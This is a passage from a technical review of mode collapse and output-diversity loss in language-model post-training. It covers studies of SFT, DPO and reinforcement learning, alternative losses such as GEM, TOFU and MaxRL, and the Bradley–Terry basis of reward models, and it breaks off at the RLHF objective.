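Some early reports attributed mode collapse to RLHF, including one about an OpenAI model that kept answering a certain prompt with "97". OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples, not trained it with RLHF. The post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compares the fine-tuned model with its base model and a later RLHF model. The RLHF model did not collapse to "97", and on another prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. Results from a few prompts are not conclusive, but they show that RLHF was not the only possible cause.

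*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) sampled 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different kinds of author. The study compared released versions, so it does not separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF.

O'Mahony and colleagues trained their own series of models to measure each step. They distinguished variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites other studies that found the steepest drop in diversity at different stages depending on the task: the reward step in creative tasks, SFT in reasoning, and direct preference optimization (DPO) in storytelling. DPO is a form of preference training that learns directly from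 pairs of better and worse answers.

### Repeated training on mathematics

The case against SFT in reasoning comes from Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 examples based on rephrased mathematics problems. They estimated success rates by sampling 100 solutions to each test problem.

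Pass@1 kept improving throughout training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. Increasingly, the models solved a given problem either almost every time or almost never. Gemma's samples also converged on one way of reaching the answer. They contained fewer different final answers and sequences of arithmetic, and their embeddings became more alike.

Dang and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. In a simple classifier that can fit all its training examples, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after the classifier gets every example right. This drives its probabilities towards 0 or 1, including on new examples that it gets wrong. Dang and colleagues demonstrate the effect in such a classifier and think something similar happens in language models. This explanation fits the earlier point about repeated passes over the same references.

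The model still gave some probability to other answers, and the second most probable was often right, but ordinary sampling kept returning the most probable one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, two attempts with the usual sampling methods solved at most 57% of the problems. A program that could instead take the model's two most probable final answers would solve 76%.

The effect was milder in a more realistic setting. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 114,000 solutions to mathematics, science and coding questions, then tested it on competition problems. Pass@16 and pass@32 didn't fall, but their gains soon slowed, while pass@1 kept rising steadily. So SFT can cause a collapse on its own, but the clearest cases involve small models and many passes over narrow data. Later training may not reverse the collapse. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in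 Reasoning* (2025), a workshop paper by the same researchers, reports that pass@k did not recover with reinforcement learning.

### Variety lost at each stage of Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released a copy of the model after each stage of training. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, published in April 2026, researchers at the University of Sheffield compared 13 of these copies, or checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other twelve came from three lines of training:

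- **Think** (three checkpoints) had SFT on about 2.3 million written-out reasoning examples from two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) went through the same stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

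The researchers used 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions on contested topics. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any written reasoning, so the measurements cover only the final answers. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, averaged over the tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
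|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

On these figures, SFT accounts for the whole net loss in the Think line and more than half of it in the Instruct line. The paper concludes that broader data shifts the sharpest drop to DPO, but its table supports this only for some tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO caused the larger loss on six tasks and SFT on the other nine. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, for example, the loss was 53 points from DPO and 20 from SFT.

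The Instruct figure for SFT is also easy to misread, because Olmo's developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its SFT rather than from the base model. The Think model had already fallen to 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%, before DPO cut it to 39% and reinforcement learning to 34%. Ordinary cross-entropy training therefore made the model's answers more varied, presumably because the new data was more varied than the model's own output. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss always reduces diversity. It fits the earlier result that maximum likelihood moves a model towards the spread of answers in its data, although a model that has already collapsed may respond differently from a fresh base model.

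RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that developers could avoid collapse by skipping SFT, because these models also improved much less than Think and Instruct. The four main RL-Zero versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model chose RL-Zero's stories over the base model's only about half the time, but chose Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. A model that stays close to the base model can easily keep its variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can cause collapse too, since its usual objectives often favour a single group of high-reward answers.

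### More varied words for the same answer

Averaged over all the tasks, semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so sixteen answers from a finished model contained fewer than two effectively different ones. Variety of wording often went the other way. The largest gap was on stories:

| Stories | Base | Think |
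|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording (n-grams) | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 |

The Sheffield researchers conclude that the trained models use varied vocabulary to say the same thing. Think's wording score ended higher than the base model's on ten of the 15 tasks, though it fell on GSM8K and algebra. The rise may overstate the gain in variety. The n-gram measure pools the words of all sixteen answers, so a base model that repeats itself within one story scores low even if its stories differ from each other. Holtzman and colleagues found that base models are prone to this kind of repetition, and fine-tuning may just have reduced it.

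The researchers also used a classifier that estimates whether two answers contradict each other. It gives 0 if the answers imply one another, 1 if they are unrelated, and more than 1 if they mostly conflict. By this measure, the diversity of the stories barely fell, from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in Think and 1.02 in Instruct. But the classifier compares each sentence only with the one in the same position in the other story, so it could score two tellings of the same plot as quite different.

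The disagreement matters most for contested topics. On PRISM, a set of prompts that often touch on values, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity, but its contradiction score stayed above 1. The researchers could not tell whether the model was still expressing different views or was just inconsistent.

### Lost errors and lost correct answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. For six tasks with checkable results, the Sheffield researchers measured semantic diversity among all sixteen answers and among only the correct ones. The model has really narrowed if diversity falls just as much among correct answers, whereas a drop only in the full set means that training has mainly removed errors.

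They attribute 83% of the drop to real narrowing on a test of following exact instructions, and 57% to 64% in mathematics. For programming, they put the share at 38% on the MBPP benchmark and under 10% on HumanEval, but these figures are doubtful. On MBPP, diversity fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all of Think's answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 among the correct ones, which would make the share about 65%, not 38%. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14% of the problems when given sixteen attempts at each, so there were few correct answers to compare.

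Repeated sampling becomes less useful when a model's correct answers become less varied. A common way to improve accuracy is majority voting, which samples many answers and takes the most frequent result. With sixteen samples, voting raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49% of the algebra problems. Voting added 7 points for Think with its reasoning switched off and 15 for an RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as varied.

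Voting can also make a model less accurate when its most frequent answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy. The paper attributes this to collapse amplifying the error, but the base model's accuracy also fell, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so a misconception can win the vote even without fine-tuning.

Unlike Dang and colleagues' small models, Olmo could generally still solve as many problems when its answers became less varied. All the checkpoints solved at least 94% of the GSM8K problems within sixteen attempts (pass@16). On algebra, pass@16 rose from 76% in the base model to 79% after Think's SFT and 83% after Instruct's. A large drop in semantic diversity therefore need not reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

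### Data, reasoning and temperature

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order, so the Sheffield researchers attribute much of the difference between them to data. They suspect that two teachers gave Think too narrow a range of answers. But no pair of models differed only in the number of teachers. The Instruct data also lacked written reasoning and included examples of calling software functions, and Instruct began from a model that had already been through Think's SFT. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one base model several times on the same prompts, changing only how many sources the answers came from.

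To test whether written reasoning was responsible for the loss of variety, the researchers made the Think models answer without it. They report that this recovered no variety. The change was small on most tasks, but in their table semantic diversity roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks, for example from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries also got much worse, so the extra variety may have been mostly errors. Either way, switching off the reasoning is not a good way to recover the base model's variety.

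The researchers sampled from every model at a temperature of 0.6, which turns a 60–40 split between two words into about 66–34 and a 90–10 split into 97.5–2.5. A fine-tuned model with stronger preferences could therefore look more collapsed at 0.6 than at 1.0. The researchers repeated the measurements at the recommended temperature of 1.0 only for the base model, whose semantic diversity was 11% lower at 0.6. Temperature is thus unlikely to explain all of a 62% drop, but we don't know how much variety the fine-tuned models would regain at 1.0.

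### Neglect and forgetting

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) attributes the loss of variety to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and forgetting patterns from pretraining that the data does not contain.

Cross-entropy allows neglect because it penalizes a model only slightly for missing a rare pattern. Suppose 2% of the reference stories take the form of letters, but the model writes letters only 0.1% of the time. The mismatch adds 0.04 nats to the average loss on the choice of form, so a short run of training may never correct it. Forgetting can occur without any mismatch with the data. If the base model sometimes wrote stories as diary entries and no reference does, training lowers the probability of diary entries and never raises it again.

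The researchers fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, and measured Self-BLEU before and after. Self-BLEU is the BLEU score between a model's answers to the same prompt, so a higher score means less variety.

| | Stories, before | Stories, after | Short prompts, before | Short prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
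| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Mistral, OLMo-2 and Pythia give the clearest evidence because they had only been pretrained before the new fine-tuning. Their overlap roughly doubled on stories and more than tripled on short prompts, without any preference training or reinforcement learning. Qwen was the only exception, and only on stories. Before the new fine-tuning, it repeatedly produced step-by-step reasoning, apparently because of its earlier training. As with Olmo, quality rose while variety fell. A judge model's average score for Mistral's stories rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5, so some of the lost variety was probably incoherence.

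These results conflict with the Olmo finding that wording often became more varied. Different metrics may explain part of the conflict, since Self-BLEU measures overlap between answers but not repetition within a single answer. The models and training data also differed. Neither study is enough to conclude that SFT generally makes wording more or less varied.

The evidence for the two proposed causes is indirect. The researchers tried one loss designed to reduce forgetting and another that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly. Each preserved more variety than cross-entropy, and combining them into the TOFU loss generally preserved the most. But the researchers also proved that the loss designed to reduce forgetting is equivalent to cross-entropy with an adjusted temperature, which directly discourages overconfidence. That loss might therefore increase variety even if forgetting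 contributed little to the problem. A more direct test would identify particular answers the base model gave and check whether they disappear during fine-tuning.

### Defaults that resist instructions

The Olmo and Alpaca experiments mostly measured what models write when the prompt leaves the choice open. In their October 2026 experiment with one-sided cultural values, Dierking and colleagues also tested whether a model could still take the other side when told to. They call it default collapse when one perspective takes over a model's answers to neutral prompts. Steerability is the ability to adopt a different perspective on request. A model could in principle lose its variety on neutral prompts and remain steerable, or the reverse.

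Each steering prompt described a principle, such as giving priority to individual autonomy, and told the model to follow it even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both sides. The models were highly steerable at first but became less so as training continued, even on topics that the training data left out. When steering failed, the model gave the answer it had been trained towards, whichever side the prompt asked for.

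Dierking and colleagues saw the same pattern with methods other than likelihood training. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF, again favouring one side throughout. Steerability fell further when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The loss appeared later in free-form answers. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the other side's option in a multiple-choice question could still generate arguments for that side. With more training, this ability declined too.

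A model might fail to follow such an instruction because it cannot identify the answer that fits, or because it can but gives its usual answer anyway. To distinguish these, Dierking and colleagues described one side's principle and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. Recognition often declined at about the same rate as steerability. Steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed. Less often, the model recognised the right answer but still did not give it.

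They then took the final Llama-3.1 models, whose recognition and steerability were both close to zero, and fine-tuned them on recognition questions covering both sides, with no steering prompts. After a few updates, both scores rose above 90% on questions outside the training set, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier fine-tuning had not erased the models' knowledge of the other side. Other models similarly recovered their mathematical ability after a little training on their own chat answers.

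The repair used the same cross-entropy loss as the SFT that caused the damage, but with answers from both sides. The improvement does not prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, and some of the improvement may have carried over from one task to the other just because of that similarity.

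## How far supervised training can be repaired

Dierking and colleagues restored a collapsed model by changing its data and keeping the cross-entropy loss. Other researchers have kept the data and changed the loss, or have trained models on text the models wrote themselves. These repairs help to show whether the loss or the data caused a problem. The old loss caused at least part of it if a new loss removes it on the same data, and the data caused most of it if the old loss works well on better data.

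### Softening the loss

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a loss called GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization). They objected that cross-entropy takes probability from every alternative to the reference and goes on taking it until nothing is left. In the simplest form of GEM, training lowers only the model's current favourite and stops once the reference has become the favourite. The version they used on real models is smoother. It relies on a sharpened copy of the model's distribution,

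$$\pi^{\beta}_j = \frac{\pi_j^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k \pi_k^{1/\beta}}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

and for a reference option $r$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = -\log \pi_r + \sum_j \pi^{\beta}_j \log \pi_j$$

Training treats the sharpened copy as a constant at each step. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second lowers the probability of whatever the model already favours. The gradient on logit $j$ comes to $\pi^{\beta}_j - \mathbf{1}[j=r]$, where cross-entropy has $\pi_j$ in place of $\pi^{\beta}_j$. With $\beta = 0.7$, the earlier example of three correct answers and one wrong one gives:

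| Answer | Probability | Cross-entropy gradient | GEM gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.59 |
| B (correct, reference) | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.71 |
| C (correct) | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| W (wrong) | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.06 |

GEM pushes A down harder than cross-entropy does and spares the rare answers. It spares C and W equally, because nothing in the formula marks C as correct. The difference between the two losses matters more later in training. When the reference has probability 0.9 and a single alternative has 0.1, the gradient on the alternative is 0.10 with cross-entropy and 0.04 with GEM.

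Li and colleagues derived GEM as a game between two distributions and showed that its solution minimises a reverse KL with an entropy bonus. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* proves that GEM amounts to cross-entropy with an adjusted temperature. The derivative of $\log \pi^{\beta}_r$ with respect to $z_j$ is $(\mathbf{1}[j=r] - \pi^{\beta}_j)/\beta$, so the loss $-\beta \log \pi^{\beta}_r$ has exactly GEM's gradient. GEM is therefore maximum likelihood applied to $\pi^{\beta}$, a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. The developer trains the model at a low temperature and then samples at the normal one, so the outputs come from a flatter distribution than the one fitted to the data.

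If the data has many references per prompt, GEM's optimum is a flattened version of the data distribution. With $\beta = 0.7$, a 90–10 split becomes about 82–18, which helps if the rarer answer is good and hurts if it is careless. If the data has one reference per prompt, the optimum still gives that reference a probability of 1, so GEM slows the approach to the sample optimum but doesn't change it. Ordinary training followed by sampling at a temperature of 1.43 has the same optimum as GEM, but fine-tuning stops well before reaching it, so the two methods can produce different models.

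In practice the slowing seems to help. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three passes over UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with answers from GPT-4 and other models. The entropy of the outputs was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. Two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay and random noise in the inputs, left the entropy at 0.41 and 0.43. On the HumanEval programming problems, a single attempt succeeded about 33% of the time with either loss, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeded on 82.5% of the problems with GEM and 75.5% with cross-entropy. GEM also caused less forgetting, as the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points after GEM and by 1.5 after cross-entropy.

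### Paying more attention to rare patterns

The TOFU loss combines GEM with a weight from focal loss, which computer-vision researchers used for data in which some classes are rare. For one reference, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{TOFU}}}{\partial z_j} = g(\pi_r)\left(\pi^{\beta}_j - \mathbf{1}[j=r]\right), \qquad g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma p (1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

With the recommended $\gamma = 3$, the weight $g$ falls from 1.29 to 0.39 to 0.004 as the model's probability for the reference token rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on tokens the model predicts poorly and almost stops once a token is likely.

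*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares these losses after one pass over the 52,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives the results for Mistral-12B, where Self-BLEU measures overlap and a judge model scores quality out of 5. The last row is λ-PR, another loss designed to trade quality against variety.

| | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality | Short prompts: overlap | Short prompts: quality |
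|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU's outputs overlapped less than GEM's on all six models tested. On stories, TOFU kept nearly all the base model's variety and most of the improvement in quality, so the training loss must account for much of the narrowing in this experiment. A diversity score means little by itself, since λ-PR's outputs were the most varied and also the worst.

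The results in mathematics are harder to interpret. After training on 100,000 worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of the GSM8K problems within 16 attempts with TOFU and 81.7% with cross-entropy, but its average attempt succeeded 46.8% of the time with TOFU and 60.1% with cross-entropy. The researchers sampled the cross-entropy model at a temperature of 1.0 and the GEM and TOFU models at 0.3, because the results of those two varied too much between runs at 1.0. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of temperature. The need for a lower temperature also suggests that the softer losses left too much probability on bad tokens as well as good ones.

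### Variety only where there is a choice

The most obvious way to keep a model's outputs varied is to add an entropy bonus at every token. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) points out that this is the same as pulling the model towards a uniform distribution over its vocabulary. The bonus therefore encourages wrong numbers after "5 × 3 =" as well as different openings at the start of a solution.

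In experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small entropy bonus barely changed the entropy, and a large one made some distributions nearly uniform and training unstable. A moderate bonus raised entropy but not accuracy. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it lowered the average score from 51.3 to 50.4. Applying the bonus only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy raised the score to 52.3. Those tokens tend to be words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the reasoning can branch, while low-entropy tokens are often names and numbers.

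Their own method, CurioSFT, adds a second target to the ordinary loss. A slowly updated copy of the model acts as a teacher, and at each token they raise the teacher's temperature until its entropy has grown by

$$\Delta_t = 0.5 \times \text{sigmoid}\bigl(2(H_t - 1.2)\bigr)$$

where $H_t$ is the teacher's entropy at that token. If $H_t$ is 0.1, the target rises by only 0.05, and if it is 2.0, by 0.42. Raising the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order, so most of the extra probability goes to continuations the model already considers plausible.

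SED-SFT also leaves most tokens alone. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and it applies a penalty only where the sum is low, which in the main experiments means about 30% of positions. The penalty is $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the reference token. *SED-SFT* describes this as pushing $p$ towards 0.5, but the combined loss, $-\log p + (p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, has the derivative

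$$-\frac{1}{p} + 2p - 1 = -\frac{(2p+1)(1-p)}{p}$$

This is negative for every $p$ below 1, so the loss keeps falling until the reference has all the probability. When $p$ is 0.8, the penalty roughly halves the gradient on the reference's logit. Like GEM, SED-SFT weakens the pull towards the sample optimum but does not move it.

Both papers tested whether variety after SFT helps reinforcement learning, which can reinforce only solutions the model sometimes writes. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after SFT and then after reinforcement learning. The first two columns come from *SED-SFT*, which used 20,000 training examples and models already trained to follow instructions. The third comes from Wang and colleagues, who used 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table includes DFT, the loss from Wu, Zhou and colleagues, which gives more weight to tokens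 to which the model already assigns high probability.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3 → 56.0 | 22.3 → 35.7 | 48.5 → 53.7 |
| DFT | 54.2 → 55.4 | 25.4 → 31.0 | 48.4 → 54.4 |
| GEM | 40.9 → 55.5 | 20.6 → 32.7 | 49.3 → 56.2 |
| SED-SFT, all tokens | 42.2 → 56.6 | 21.5 → 35.1 | |
| SED-SFT | 42.3 → 57.2 | 22.0 → 37.7 | |
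| CurioSFT | | | 51.0 → 58.7 |

Accuracy right after SFT can be a poor guide to accuracy after reinforcement learning. In the first two columns, DFT was well ahead after SFT but behind cross-entropy after reinforcement learning. It also produced the least varied solutions, with a Self-BLEU of 51.3 on competition problems for the Llama model, compared with 43.1 for cross-entropy, 38.5 for GEM and 35.6 for SED-SFT.

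Where a model's output varies matters more than how much it varies. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, CurioSFT was the most accurate method, but its entropy after SFT was 0.43, compared with 0.66 for GEM and 0.31 for cross-entropy. The base model's entropy was 0.15, so even ordinary SFT on R1's solutions left this model less certain than before, even though its entropy fell during the SFT stage.

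The gains are modest, and some depend on the settings. SED-SFT's two-point lead on Llama came from excluding 70% of positions, but excluding 50% or 80% gave 35.7, the same as cross-entropy. After reinforcement learning, GEM did worse than cross-entropy in one paper and better in the other. CurioSFT also improved two other models after reinforcement learning, by 2.3 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but each training step took about 25% longer.

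### Training on the model's own correct answers

Changing the data is a more direct test of whether the loss is the problem. Hou and colleagues' results already suggest that training with plain cross-entropy generalises much better when the data includes many correct answers per problem. When a program can check answers, the model can generate these itself.

In STaR (2022), a model writes out its reasoning for each problem and is fine-tuned on the attempts that reach the known answer, and then the process repeats. If the model fails a problem, it is given the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. RAFT (2023) samples several answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on those that a reward model scores highest.

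Both methods keep the ordinary loss but change the distribution the references come from. In the four-answer example, the attempts that pass a check consist of A, B and C in the proportions 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. Averaged over these references, the gradient is the same as with a loss that rewards the whole set of correct answers. The check only has to determine whether an answer is right, so nobody needs to list the correct answers in advance. A check of the final result will still let through bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. Problems the model never solves add nothing to the data unless someone provides help.

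Repeating the process also tends to make the model's answers less varied. Suppose a model gives A and B equally often, and in each round we draw 16 answers and refit the model to match them. A 9–7 split is as likely to favour A as B, so the expected share of each stays at 50%. But the next round starts from the new split, and nothing restores the balance. On average, the chance that two of the model's answers differ falls by a sixteenth per round, from 50% to about 26% after ten rounds.

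Huang and colleagues prove a more general version. Under a condition on how entropy curves as the parameters change, training a model repeatedly on its own samples lowers its expected entropy, even though the average change in the parameters is zero. They saw this downward trend when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own answers to GSM8K problems. When they instead lowered the probability of every answer the model produced, entropy tended to rise at individual steps, but the occasional drops were large, and the long-run trend was still downward. A fixed set of references avoids this drift because the target does not change as the model changes.

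### Maximising the chance of any correct answer

Filtering is wasteful when correct answers are rare. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method, MaxRL, that uses every batch of attempts and comes closer to maximum likelihood as the number of attempts grows. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model solves a given problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward maximises the average of $\rho$. In the limit, MaxRL maximises the average of $\log \rho$, the log probability of producing any correct answer. The two gradients differ by a factor:

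$$\nabla_\theta \log \rho = \frac{1}{\rho} \nabla_\theta \rho$$

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, and one it solves half the time gets a weight of 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives both a weight of 1. The logarithm also has a useful expansion:

$$\log \rho = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-\rho)^k}{k}$$

The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-\rho)^k$, so maximising $\log \rho$ amounts to improving pass@k for every $k$ at once, with less weight on larger $k$. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only pass@1. With $N$ attempts per problem, MaxRL covers pass@1 through pass@$N$, and it needs only a small change to the program. If $K$ of the attempts are correct, it adds up their gradients and divides by $K$ instead of $N$. A single success in 16 attempts therefore counts 16 times as much as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning.

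The researchers first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also compute the exact likelihood. With enough attempts, MaxRL closely matched cross-entropy training, while ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress from a low starting point. They then trained a small model on a million mazes. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO, a standard method, with 128.

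The mathematics experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 problems. In seven of eight comparisons, the model trained with MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the base model and a model trained with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. With a perfect checker to pick out correct solutions, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

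These results are evidence against the idea that likelihood itself is the wrong quantity. The logarithm worked better than the plain success rate once it was applied to the probability of being right instead of the probability of one text. But as Huang and colleagues note, MaxRL pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary reinforcement learning on any single problem, and differs only in how it weights problems. It helps a model solve hard problems, but has no special tendency to bring back a neglected correct answer to an easy one. It also requires that each answer be graded as simply right or wrong.

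### Letting a teacher score the student's text

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, a stronger teacher model computes how probable it finds that answer, and training raises or lowers the answer's probability according to

$$\log \pi_T(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. On average, this minimises the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. Suppose the reference is "The meeting is on Tuesday", and the student writes "It's on Tuesday" with a probability of 0.5. If the teacher also gives that answer 0.5, the difference is zero and training leaves it alone. If the student writes "The meeting is on Thursday" with a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the difference is −3.9, and training pushes it down hard. Cross-entropy would have pushed both alternatives down equally. Because the student writes the text, training also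 covers the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Developers of recent large models such as Kimi K3 use the method, partly to combine several specialised models into one.

Huang and colleagues analysed when on-policy distillation should beat SFT on the teacher's answers by comparing the noise in the two methods. If the student already matches the teacher, every difference between their log probabilities is zero, so on-policy distillation changes nothing. SFT still needlessly raises the probability of whichever answer the teacher happened to give and lowers the rest. If the student often writes text to which the teacher assigns almost no probability, the differences become very large and their noise can grow without limit, while the noise in SFT stays bounded. The teacher's probabilities may also be unreliable on text unlike anything it would write.

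Their experiments compared the two methods by average score on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Student | Teacher | Before | SFT | On-policy distillation | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same model after 50 steps of GRPO | 8.1 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same model after 200 steps of GRPO | 8.1 | 26.1 | 26.6 | 23.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL | 53.6 | 72.9 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
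| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL | 15.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 | 72.3 |

The advantage with nearby teachers is small and comes from single runs. Both kinds of student also scored higher than those teachers, which imitation alone does not explain, so gaps of half a point or a point are weak evidence. On-policy distillation failed much more clearly in the last row, where it left the student worse than it started, while plain SFT more than tripled the student's score. Fixed text can therefore be an advantage for a weak student, as Zhao and colleagues noted. Huang and colleagues mention the natural compromise of starting with SFT and switching to on-policy distillation once the student is close enough to its teacher.

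### What still needs a judge

GEM, TOFU, SED-SFT and CurioSFT all use the model's own probabilities to decide which alternatives to protect. This works if the model already ranks good answers above bad ones. If it gives similar probabilities to "It's on Tuesday" and "The meeting is on Thursday", all four could protect the wrong day along with the different wording. They can reduce narrowing while staying close to maximum likelihood, but they add no information about which answers are right.

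The other repairs get that information from outside the model. STaR and MaxRL need a way to check results, RAFT needs a reward model, and on-policy distillation needs a better model than the one being trained. With any of these, maximum likelihood training can favour correct answers over wrong ones without favouring a single wording. The loss cannot supply these judgements itself, just as it could not supply the quality markers in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining data.

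These repairs suit mathematics and programming because answers are easy to check. No program can check a eulogy or advice about a quarrel, and using a teacher model to judge them leaves open how the teacher learned to judge. People therefore have to supply the judgement at some point, and they may find it easier to choose between two drafts than to write a good one or define what makes a draft acceptable.

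## How preference methods replace the reference with a comparison

In preference methods, a judge reads a prompt $x$ and two answers and picks the better one. The winning answer is written $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$. A collection of these comparisons is called preference data. Both answers may be poor, so the winner is not necessarily worth copying.

### From comparisons to scores

Most preference methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score $r(x, y)$, usually called its reward, and that a judge's choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

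$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\bigr)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%.

A reward model learns these scores. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number for the whole answer, and train it to minimise

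$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. This is still cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the data, but the data is now a judgment of which answer is better instead of a text to reproduce. The reward model therefore never has to give a particular wording a high probability. It can also give high scores to any number of good answers, because scores don't have to sum to 1 as probabilities do.

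The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose one judge ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores fits this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

### Training against the score

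RLHF trains a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The objective is

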